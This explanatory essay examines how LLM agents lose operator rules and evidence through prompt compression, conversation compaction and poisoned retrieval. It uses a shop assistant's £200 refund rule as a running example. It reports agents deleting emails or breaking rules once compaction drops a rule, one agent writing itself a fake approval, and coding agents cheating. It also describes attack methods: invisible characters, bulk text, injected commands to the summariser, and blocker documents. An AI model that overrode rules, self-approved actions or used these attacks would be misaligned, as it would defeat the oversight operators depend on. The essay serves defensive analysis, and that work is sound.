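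*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (2026) emphasizes this separation in its study of models that process images. Some of these systems discard more of an image under heavy load, so an altered image can look harmless in a test without compression but cause failures when the system discards more. A prompt compressor that cuts more under load would have the same problem. The shop might test its assistant on a quiet morning and find nothing wrong, but the compressor could then delete the £200 rule during a sale.

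The revised paper also changes the attack so that trusted and untrusted text share a budget, as in the example of the manager's rule, and the attacker edits only the untrusted part. The compressor can then discard evidence that the task needs, or safety rules that the attacker never touched. In the new method, COMA, the attacker develops the edits on their own stand-in compressors and models, then uses them against the target. Across three tasks and six compressors, COMA succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative attack. Some of the 71% may be ordinary compression loss, but that loss alone can't explain the 50-point gap if the alternative attacks went through the same compressors.

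Such an edit need not contain a meaningful instruction or survive compression. A detector placed before the compressor therefore reads a harmless email, and one placed after it may find no trace of the edit. Moving the perplexity filter after the compressor would not help. Nagle and colleagues point out that a compressed prompt only has to make sense to the main model, not to a person. Removing predictable words makes text look strange, so the filter would flag legitimate prompts too. Comparing the text before and after compression could still reveal that the rule is missing.

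In their first version, Liu and colleagues proposed a different check, which makes small neutral changes to the input and tests whether the model's answer stays the same. This could plausibly work, because an edit that barely moves a word across the cut-off might fail after another small change. But honest text near the cut-off could be just as unstable, and the check needs extra runs of the model. A project page at the group's own university, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, titled *Defense on the Confused Deputy Attack on context compressor of LLM Agent*, states that no practical defence can yet effectively block attacks on context compressors. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority, which here is the compressor's authority to delete the shop's rules.

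### Invisible characters as copy protection

Content owners can use the same weakness against people who copy their work. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) proposes CAPE, a method that adds invisible characters to a text before its owner publishes it. Human readers see no change, but an agent that scrapes and compresses the page produces a damaged version. Wang presents this as a fallback for when access controls fail. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, which lists the pages they should not visit, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser can get past many blocks.

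The compressor in this case is often a language model that rewrites a page in fewer words. CAPE searches for invisible characters that disturb the model's predictions of what to write next, since the model doesn't rank tokens and so has no cut-off to exploit. It starts with a compressor with open internals, then adapts the characters to closed compressors based on how their output changes. Wang counts two kinds of damage: broken output, such as repetition or text that stops early, and fluent output that omits facts.

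Wang tested CAPE on long articles, code and records of conversations. It caused up to 75.8% more information loss than the strongest alternative, which is a relative figure and not the share of information lost. The visible difference from the original was 1.4% on Wang's measure. In workflows that used GitHub Copilot and LangGraph, a framework for building agents, accuracy on later tasks fell by up to 59.7%. These are the best results rather than averages, but they show that the effect isn't confined to small research compressors.

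CAPE assumes that the scraper passes the text on without cleaning it because, Wang argues, aggressive cleaning could remove useful content. Deleting invisible characters does damage Persian spelling and some emoji, but plain English prose loses almost nothing. The clean-up filter that Mady and colleagues built already deletes them, so CAPE will probably work only until the people who run scrapers learn about it.

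It also can't distinguish a scraper from a customer's assistant. If the coffee machine's manufacturer protected its online manual this way, a blind customer who asked an assistant to summarise the cleaning instructions could get a damaged summary, and the shop's own assistant could lose the warranty terms.

Invisible characters are easier for the shop to deal with, because its application can strip them. If a supplier instead replaces ordinary words with other ordinary words, the application has nothing to strip.

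## Conversation summaries that lose a safety rule

Even if the prompt compressor keeps the manager's £200 rule, the agent can drop it later when compacting the conversation into a summary. An attacker can influence this step too, but the agent can also drop a rule when no attacker is involved.

### When and how agents compact

Compaction usually triggers at 90–95% of the tokens the model can read at once, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Developers can set the trigger lower to save money, or because models handle long inputs less well. In Anthropic's developer guide, *Compaction*, the default trigger is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, although Anthropic's recent models can read a million.

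Once a conversation passes the trigger, Anthropic's server has Claude write a summary and drops the earlier messages from later requests. In the default prompt, Anthropic asks Claude for anything that would help it continue the task, such as the task's current state and next steps, but doesn't mention rules. Developers can replace this prompt, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends doing so when the default summary omits something that a later turn needs. But a developer has to notice the omission first. This is harder on OpenAI's service because the compacted history is encrypted, and an operator can't read it to look for a missing rule.

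In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models summarise conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged between 349 and 857 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of conversation. Agent programs usually then put the summary into the conversation as if the user had typed it. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every summary went back into the conversation as a user message. They found the same design in the code of eight other agent programs.

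Some rules don't depend on the summary. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule in the project's main instruction file survives compaction, but a rule that applies only to certain files becomes part of the history that Claude summarises. The manager typed her rule into the conversation, so it survives only if the summary includes it. Some agents also keep the latest messages word for word, but this doesn't preserve a rule given at the start of a long conversation.

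### A rule against emailing outsiders

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant whose one standing rule is never to email anybody outside the company. Early in the session, the user asks it to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The assistant refuses and sends the message to someone inside the company instead. It then reads files and calls tools until the conversation is long enough to trigger compaction. The summary records the state of the work but leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant emails the contract to the lawyer.

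A content-based detector could correctly score every text in this story as harmless. The summary omits the safety rule, but what it includes is accurate, and the detector would find only a description of unfinished work.

Something similar seems to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that the agent deleted everything in the real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent then "lost my original instruction". This is Yue's own diagnosis, and Yue wasn't sure of having earlier removed all the instructions telling the agent to be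 proactive.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and an inbox of 460 emails. They ran the task 20 times up to the first compaction and continued each run in five ways, with messages such as "continue" that gave no permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. The rate was 37% (28 of 75) when the summary had dropped the instruction and 8% (2 of 25) when the summary had kept it. The 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs would be.

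Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of continuations in which the agent deleted something from 30 to 13, which is a large improvement but didn't make this model reliable. In one of the 13, the agent wrote itself something resembling an approval and then deleted an email.

### Nine rules and seven models

Chen turned the email story into a benchmark with nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that would break the rule. The agent has all the information it needs to carry out the request and must answer with a single tool call. A program then checks the call, for example by looking for a recipient outside the company, so no second model has to judge whether the agent misbehaved.

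Chen tested seven models under seven conditions. Each model attempted nine tasks three times in each condition, which makes 27 episodes per model per condition and 1,323 in total. The table shows four of the conditions.

| Share of episodes that broke the rule | No rule given | Rule in full view | After compaction | After compaction with added bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 48% |
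| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 26% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% | 26% |

No model broke a rule that it could still read. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 57 of 189 episodes (30%). Chen repeated the test on five of the models with twice as many attempts and found an increase of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). The effect is therefore well established for this benchmark, though it varies widely between models.

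Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had received no rules. That difference could easily be chance. Five of the seven models did better after compaction than with no rules, presumably because some of their summaries kept the rules.

The 30% also depends on how short the summaries had to be. Chen set a tight word limit on purpose. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Even 300 words may not be enough for longer sessions. Chen's were only a few thousand tokens long, and a 300-word summary of 100,000 tokens has to leave out far more. Long tasks also involve more than one compaction. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from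 zero to 78% over four rounds, because a later summary can't recover what an earlier one dropped.

### Whether the missing rule is the cause

Compaction removes many details besides the rule, so the violations might have another cause. In sessions from five agents, Chen had a separate language model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it had survived. These counts include sessions with an attacker as well as plain compaction. Zero violations in 90 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

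Two other methods gave nearly the same split as the judge, which could be wrong about some summaries. A keyword search covering all seven models gave violation rates of 1% in 207 episodes with the rule and 43% in 360 without it. It agreed with the judge 83% of the time. Chen also took a majority vote of three judges on 81 episodes, which gave rates of 0% in the 18 with the rule and 40% in the 63 without it. One of those judges marked every summary as having lost the rule, so a summary counted as intact only if the other two both marked it intact.

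Even a clean split doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because a summary that omits the rule may be worse in other ways too. Chen's best evidence is an experiment on GLM-5.1 that varied only whether the summary included the rule. GLM obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't responsible. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

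Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rates for the five tasks with organisation-specific rules, based on 15 episodes per combination.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's perfect score in the main test evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. The table supports Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser, but not the claim that they don't depend on the agent. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5 of 15, so the choice of agent also matters once the rule is missing. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser can therefore change how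 often the agent breaks rules, even if the agent stays the same.

### Rules that training doesn't teach

Compaction raised violations by 50 points on the five organisation-specific rules and by only 6 points on four norms that models usually learn in training.

| Rule | Increase after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Don't email outsiders | 62 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 points |
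| Send status reports through the approved channel | 43 points |
| Change databases only in the approved region | 33 points |
| Don't delete production data | 14 points |
| Don't read private access keys | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |
| Don't switch off audit logging | 0 points |

Each figure comes from only 21 episodes per condition, so the order within each group means little, but the gap between the groups is large. A model that learned in training to protect social security numbers doesn't need a reminder, but training can't teach it that this shop's manager wants to approve refunds above £200. Of the nine, the spending limit is the most similar to the manager's rule, and agents broke it in 9 of 21 episodes after compaction. A safety test that used only requests nearly any model refuses would show almost no effect from compaction.

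The effect of compaction on a rule depends on where the rule is stored. Chen gave three models the same organisation-specific rules in four places. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when a user had typed the rule, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which that setup kept intact. The shop's developer could therefore protect the £200 rule by writing it in the system prompt, but the manager usually can't edit that prompt during a conversation.

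### Bulk that contains no command

Chen tested two ways for an outsider to make a summary more likely to lose the safety rule. The first, which Chen calls the volume attack, adds a large amount of harmless-looking text to something the agent reads, such as a document or a tool's output. The text contains no command or false claim and doesn't mention the rule.

The results don't show that bulk added by an attacker causes more violations than ordinary compaction. Across all seven models, 26% of episodes with the added bulk ended in a violation (49 of 189), compared with 30% without an attacker. Five models broke the rules less often with the bulk, and two broke them more often.

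Chen emphasises Gemini-3.5-flash, whose violation rate rose from 4% to 19%, or from 1 violation to 5 with 27 episodes per condition. If the bulk had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in five, so at least one of the seven models would probably show one. Claude's result is less likely to be chance. Its violations fell from 5 to none, which would happen about one time in twenty if the bulk had no effect.

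The GLM results are somewhat better evidence. In another test on the five organisation-specific rules, a long adversarial document without an explicit command led to violations 85% of the time on DeepSeek, 40% on GLM and 40% on Claude. When each model worked from its own summary with no attacker, the rates on those tasks were 93%, 7% and 47%. The document may therefore have damaged GLM's summaries, which otherwise led to few violations, while DeepSeek and Claude did no worse with the document than without it. Chen didn't design the two tests to be compared, so their settings may differ.

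However, the benchmark doesn't test whether added bulk can trigger compaction, which is the main thing an attacker would gain from it. The benchmark compacts every conversation, with or without the bulk, so the bulk can only compete with the rule for space in the summary. In a real application, whether compaction happens usually depends on the conversation's length. Suppose the shop's assistant compacts at 150,000 tokens and a refund case normally ends at 90,000. The rule then stays in full view, and in Chen's tests no agent broke a rule in full view. If the customer's correspondence adds 70,000 tokens, compaction happens before the assistant decides about the £340.

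Let q be the share of cases that would have reached compaction anyway, and suppose the bulk always triggers it. With Chen's rates, the attacker's gain in percentage points is

gain = 26 − 30q.

If every case would have compacted anyway, as in the benchmark, q is 1 and the attacker loses 4 points. If none would have, the attacker gains 26 points, and if a fifth would have, the gain is 20 points. This is the adversarial information loss from the previous section, measured in broken rules instead of wrong answers. The exact numbers won't carry over to a shop, since Chen's conversations were short and the summaries very tight, but they show why the attack can matter even though 26% is less than 30%.

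Compaction has to happen before the assistant acts, and the attacker has some control over this because adding text can trigger it sooner. More text can also cause additional rounds of compaction, each of which may lose the rule. The attacker needs far more text if the model compacts near a limit of one million tokens, and many applications cut long tool outputs. Somebody must also make the request that breaks the rule, though in the shop the support worker does this in good faith.

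A detector could flag such correspondence only for its length. But a customer with an unusually complicated complaint might send just as much in good faith, and a filter that blocked long messages would discard the evidence for that complaint.

### Commands aimed at the summariser

Chen's second attack puts a command into a document, telling the summariser to leave the rule out. This is an ordinary prompt injection with an unusual target, and a detector that scans the document can look for the command. Across the seven models, a fixed version of the attack led to violations in 28% of episodes, again slightly fewer than compaction caused without an attacker.

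Chen then tried several wordings of the command on three models and kept the most successful one for each. Violation rates for the organisation-specific rules reached 100% on DeepSeek, 85% on GLM and 65% on Claude. Chen describes this as defeating every model and stresses that Claude had completely resisted the fixed command. A fairer baseline is the long document without a command, which already produced rates of 85%, 40% and 40%, so the best commands added 15, 45 and 25 percentage points.

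The fixed command lowered Claude's rate from 40% to zero. Perhaps the request to omit the rule drew attention to it and made the summary more likely to include it, though Chen didn't test this. If so, attackers would sometimes do better to use bulk text without a command, which is also harder to detect.

### Tests in agent frameworks

Chen also ran the test with components that developers use to build agents. Each row in the table is based on 20 episodes.

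| Component | How it shortens the conversation | Agent | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with a summary step | Writes a summary | DeepSeek | 65% |
| LangMem's summary component | Writes a summary | DeepSeek | 95% |
| LangMem's summary component | Writes a summary | GLM | 70% |
| AutoGen's buffered context | Keeps only recent messages | DeepSeek | 100% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Receives a summary that Chen's program made | DeepSeek | 35% |

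These results show that the problem also occurs outside Chen's own program. We can't tell from them how common it is, because four of the five rows use DeepSeek, which tied for the worst result in the main test. The last row only confirms that an agent built with OpenAI's kit can act on a bad summary, since that run didn't use the kit's own compaction.

GLM's summaries kept the rules in the main test, but with LangMem the agent broke them 70% of the time. The framework's settings can apparently cause a model to drop rules that its summaries would otherwise keep. AutoGen's component always deletes an old rule because it keeps only recent messages.

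Deleting text by position can also preserve a rule. Chen compared four ways to shorten the history and found violations in 38% of episodes when the agent kept only recent messages, 36% with summaries made in stages and 26% with a single summary. There were no violations when the agent kept both the start and the end of the conversation. That method worked because the rule came at the start. If the manager had mentioned her limit halfway through, the method would probably have deleted it.

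### Which user instructions summaries drop

Chen's nine tasks all prohibit something. Wang and colleagues studied a wider range of "side constraints", their term for user instructions that govern how an agent works but aren't the task itself. They wrote 15 of them in five groups and placed each in the first user message of 50 long conversations. They repeated this for tool use, web research and ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 judged whether each instruction was still in the compacted text.

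On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, even though its conversations were more than twice as long, while the other compactors kept about 6%. The two weakest, one that kept only the last five turns and one that deleted individual tokens, lost practically all of them. A better summariser can therefore keep many more instructions, but even with GPT-5.4-mini the share kept ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation.

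On average, compactors kept instructions about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, least often. They tended to keep preferences between equally good answers, such as using metric units, most often, but the best compactor that Wang and colleagues compared on this point kept only 36% of them. Compactors sometimes lost rules about what the agent may do, such as waiting for approval, as often as instructions about how to work.

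Survival also depended on where an instruction appeared. With one of the summarisers, 36% of instructions placed at the start of a tool-use conversation survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The request to summarise comes last, so the summariser may give more weight to text near it. Survival was higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Calling an instruction important or repeating it made it more likely to survive, but the gains levelled off. The manager typed her rule once, near the start, so by these measures it is less likely to survive.

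Some of the damage in the longest conversations happens without compaction. Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of the instructions.

| What the model received | Share of clear responses that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full conversation without the instruction | 28% |
| Full conversation with the instruction | 73% |
| Compacted conversation | 32% |
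| Compacted conversation with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all the benefit of giving the instruction. But the model also ignored the instruction about a quarter of the time when it had the full 100,000-token conversation, so a longer context limit wouldn't solve the whole problem. Chen's perfect result for rules in full view is probably due in part to the short conversations.

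Summaries seem to lose fewer instructions in real sessions than in these tests. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between programmers and Claude Code and found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 user instructions. Many of those instructions described the product, and Claude Code needs such details to continue the work. The summaries lost 6% of the requested features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

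*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) explains that a compactor with no information about which sentences are safety rules shortens them at the same rate as the surrounding text. But in the sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, prohibitions disappeared about six times as often as feature requests, which suggests that summarisers are more likely to drop rules than other text. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition.

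### How far the summary prompt matters

Anthropic's default prompt doesn't mention rules, so asking for them is an obvious remedy. Wang and colleagues compared that prompt with OpenClaw's, which comes from a program called Pi and has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

| Share of instructions kept | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
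| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Pi's prompt helped a great deal with tool use and research but made results worse in chat. The chat conversations were unusual because Wang and colleagues made each one by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date by the last. Pi's prompt also describes the conversation as one with a coding assistant, which may make it a poor fit for general chat.

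Instructions survived more often in chat when Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction from the user. The survival rate rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so an operator should probably do it, but most of the instructions still disappeared. Storing rules outside the summary and adding them back afterwards worked much better.

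Newer models don't reliably follow such a request either. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, and their summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment can't show that losing the rules led them to cheat.

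## Documents that push evidence out of search results

The £200 rule reached the assistant before compaction removed it, but the returns policy may not reach the assistant at all. The policy sits in a store with thousands of other documents, and the assistant receives it only if the search ranks it among the best few matches for the support worker's request. An outsider who can add documents to the store can change that ranking without editing the policy.

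### A fixed number of places

Searches of this kind usually compare meanings instead of exact words. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the request q, and the search then scores each document d by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the request's vector is (3, 4) and the returns policy's is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A leaflet at (5, 0) has a similarity to the request of 15/25 = 0.6.

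The main model receives the k highest-scoring documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this step, which has no minimum score. A document gets a place by scoring higher than its competitors, so it can lose that place even if its own score stays the same.

Suppose k is five and a supplier adds three documents about refunds for coffee machines.

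| Document | Similarity to the request | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's guide to coffee machine refunds | 0.91 | Not in the store | 1 |
| Supplier's answers to common refund questions | 0.89 | Not in the store | 2 |
| Supplier's page on sending machines to the factory | 0.88 | Not in the store | 3 |
| Customer's email | 0.86 | 1 | 4 |
| Order record | 0.84 | 2 | 5 |
| Shop's returns policy | 0.81 | 3 | 6 |
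| Warranty leaflet | 0.77 | 4 | 7 |
| Cleaning guide | 0.74 | 5 | 8 |

The assistant no longer receives the policy, which is the only document that shows whether this customer may return the machine. The three new documents can be accurate and free of commands, so a detector that scored each of them as harmless would be correct.

If the evidence has rank r and m added documents score higher, its new rank is r + m. It drops out when r + m is greater than k, so the attacker needs

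m = k − r + 1

documents. That is three in the example, five if the policy had ranked first, and one if it had ranked fifth. Raising k to ten would raise the number from three to eight, but the main model would have to read twice as many documents for every request.

The attacker may need fewer files than this suggests. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that applications usually cut documents into passages before computing the vectors, and the search ranks the passages. One long guide from the supplier could take three of the five places. Mu and colleagues also describe a common second stage, in which a reranker more carefully compares the request with a longer list of candidates and picks the final k. This can correct a poor first ranking, but the number of places is still fixed.

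### Misleading text and missing text

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* distinguishes two kinds of harm, though a single document can cause both. In context contamination, the content of an added document misleads the model. In information starvation, an added document takes the place of evidence the model needs. The accurate pages in the example starve the assistant of evidence, while a supplier's page with a false return period would contaminate its context.

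*Beyond Explicit Refusals* controls for displacement, so its results measure only contamination. The test system normally retrieved five passages, but the researchers raised this to six whenever they added a document. One new document can lower each existing passage by at most one rank, so the original five were all still retrieved. Any remaining harm had to come from the added document's content.

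The same control could measure starvation. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly with no added documents, 60% with three added documents and five places, and 85% with the same three documents and eight places. The extra places recover the 25 points lost to missing evidence. The remaining 5-point loss comes from the content of the added documents or the extra length. The closest published experiments each lack some part of this comparison, so there is much less evidence about starvation than about contamination.

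### Soft failures

Using the larger window, the researchers tested whether one added document per question could cause a soft failure, meaning a fluent answer that discusses the topic without answering the question. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", a model might describe the song and then explain that sources disagree. The added documents contained made-up claims of conflicts between sources, gaps in the data or confidentiality rules, which lead a cautious model to hedge.

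GPT-4.1 mini graded the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 5. A score from 2.0 to 3.5 counted as a soft failure and anything lower as an open refusal. The researchers kept only questions that the system had answered well without the added document. In every combination of three question sets and three small models, more than 79% of the answers became soft failures and fewer than 15% became refusals.

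Detectors did badly on both the documents and the answers. A perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.55 on general questions, 0.76 on questions that combine several facts, and 0.20 on financial questions, much worse than guessing. Standard classifiers for refusals and jailbreaks flagged almost none of the answers. A user who receives such an answer will probably conclude that the store doesn't contain the information.

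Retrieving more documents did not help either. As the number retrieved (k) rose from four to ten, the attack's success rate stayed above 85% on all three models, and on Mistral-7B it rose from 86% to 92%. A larger k can bring a displaced returns policy back into the results, but a misleading document can still cause harm when the policy is retrieved with it.

### Blocker documents

Earlier attacks tried to make systems openly refuse to answer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means giving search results to a language model. They added one "blocker" document for each question. It began with the question, which put it in the top five search results more than 97% of the time, and continued with 50 tokens selected by an automated search. Depending on the model and the data, this stopped the system from answering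 between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before.

The blockers had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for the ordinary documents retrieved for the same questions. Shafran and colleagues call these documents "easy to detect". Blockers written by another language model had normal perplexity but worked less well in almost every test.

A blocker also takes one of the five places, so the researchers checked whether losing a document caused the refusals. They concluded that the blocker's content caused them. This is plausible, since four clean documents usually remained, but that conclusion makes the study further evidence of contamination rather than starvation.

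StruQ trains a model to ignore commands in outside data, but the optimised blockers contained no commands, which limited what it could do against them. On 20 questions, blockers succeeded 60% of the time against an undefended Llama-7B and 80% of the time against a version with StruQ. SecAlign, a later method, cut the rate to 15%. With only 20 questions, the rise under StruQ could be chance, but there is no sign that StruQ helped.

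Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the 2024 attack on nine newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Averaged over three question sets, the attack succeeded 30% of the time, and 7% when Meta's Prompt-Guard screened new documents before they entered the store. Screening at that point has an advantage over screening search results, because a blocked document can't take up a place in the results. But Li and colleagues screened only the attackers' uploads, so their figures don't show how many honest documents the detector would have blocked.

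The TabooRAG attack falsely presents the question's topic as a legal or safety risk, using ordinary prose that contains no command, and the model then declines to answer. The attack succeeded 66% of the time without an injection detector and 62% with one, so neither the detector nor newer models solve the contamination problem.

### Answers after the missing evidence returns

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring starvation in a model's answers. For each question in one set, they took the search results, including the attacker's documents, and added every missing document known to contain the answer. If an attack worked by pushing evidence out, putting the evidence back should stop it.

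The table gives averages over the nine models. PoisonedRAG is an older attack that adds five documents per question. Li and colleagues adapted it to cause refusals.

| Attack | Documents added per question | Answers blocked, ordinary search | Answers blocked, evidence put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 44% | 8% |
| Blocker document | 1 | 33% | 21% |
| TabooRAG | 1 | 68% | 63% |

PoisonedRAG lost more than four-fifths of its effect. Its five documents could fill all five places in the search results, so the model might receive no evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack relied on replacing the evidence, while TabooRAG changed how the model judged the question.

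The 36-point drop probably overstates the effect of starvation. Li and colleagues put back every document that contained the answer, including any that the search would have missed without an attack, so the model may have had more evidence than in normal use. This seems to matter, because the blocker's success rate still fell by 12 points even though one blocker can displace only one document. Part of that fall must be due to extra evidence outweighing the blocker's content, unless the displaced document was often the one with the answer. PoisonedRAG's documents were also written to cause refusals, whereas a pure test of starvation would fill the five places with accurate text.

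The system told each model to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved text did not contain the answer, and Li and colleagues counted that reply as a blocked answer. The attack therefore counted as successful when a model responded correctly to missing evidence. In the shop, that reply would delay a refund but would not cause a mistaken payment. It would be more dangerous if the assistant found the supplier's factory refund terms in its results and applied them as if they were the shop's. Li and colleagues counted only unanswered questions, so such an error would not appear in their results.

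### Counting the evidence that drops out

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured displacement in the search results themselves. They used two public collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). They also used 623 questions for which people had already marked the relevant documents. Each added document repeated the question and ended with a short planted instruction, such as a request to translate the answer.

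The search combined keyword matching with a method based on meaning and returned ten documents. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the ten was relevant.

| Documents added per question | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 55.1% |

Sung and colleagues added five documents to each collection, making up 0.10% to 0.14% of it. Across the three search methods tested in this way, these documents cut the share of questions whose search results contained evidence by 6 to 12 percentage points.

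The loss would probably be much larger if the search returned fewer documents. Sung and colleagues also report nDCG, a measure of search quality in which a relevant document at rank r counts for 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place counts for 1 and sixth place for 0.36. With BGE-small, a modern embedding model, five added documents lowered the nDCG on SciFact from 0.713 to 0.269, or 38% of its original value. Roughly the same drop would happen if the added documents usually took the first five places and moved the best evidence from first to sixth. That evidence would still appear in a search that returned ten documents, but not in one that returned five.

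The planted instruction contributed almost nothing to this. On SciFact, nDCG was 0.269 when the added documents contained only the question and 0.271 when they also contained the instruction. On NFCorpus, the documents without the instruction did more damage, lowering nDCG from 0.345 to 0.137, compared with 0.205 for those with it. An attacker who only wants to displace evidence can therefore leave out the instruction, which is the only part an injection detector looks for.

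The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question either. For each of 162 long questions, Sung and colleagues built documents around two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its useful words. At least one such document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, that rose to 89.5%. A supplier could easily guess that somebody at the shop will ask about refunds and coffee machines.

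A document that repeats a question word for word looks odd, so Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the question's words. This removed every document that repeated the full question, but it also made searches without an attack less accurate. Their nDCG fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, and by half on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus questions have about two and a half useful words on average, and an ordinary document on the subject will often contain all of them. The rule also failed to remove documents built around only four words of the question, which appeared in the results for 78% of SciFact questions and 22% of NFCorpus questions.

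Reranking for variety did not keep the added documents out either. It demotes candidates that resemble those already chosen, which should work against five near-copies. On SciFact it raised the nDCG under attack from 0.183 to 0.234, but at least one added document still appeared for every question. The method picks the best match first, which was usually one of the attacker's documents.

Sung and colleagues counted lost evidence but did not pass the search results to a language model, so they can't say how many answers would have changed. The evidence test by Li and colleagues does look at answers, but it uses documents that were also written to mislead.

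### Documents that match many requests

So far, each added document has targeted one question, but a hub is a document that ranks highly for many unrelated requests. Some hubs arise naturally because, in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points are unusually close to many others.

An attacker can make a much stronger hub than those that occur naturally. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered an image using 100 random captions, then ran image searches using 25,000 other captions as queries. The altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of them, while the most common natural hub ranked first for 102. The result may not carry over to text, because an attacker can adjust an image's pixels by tiny amounts but can change a document only a word or character at a time.

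A hub can appear in the results of many searches, but it displaces only one document from each. With k at five, that is the document that would have come fifth. To push the returns policy out of the results from third place, an attacker would need three hubs that all score above it.

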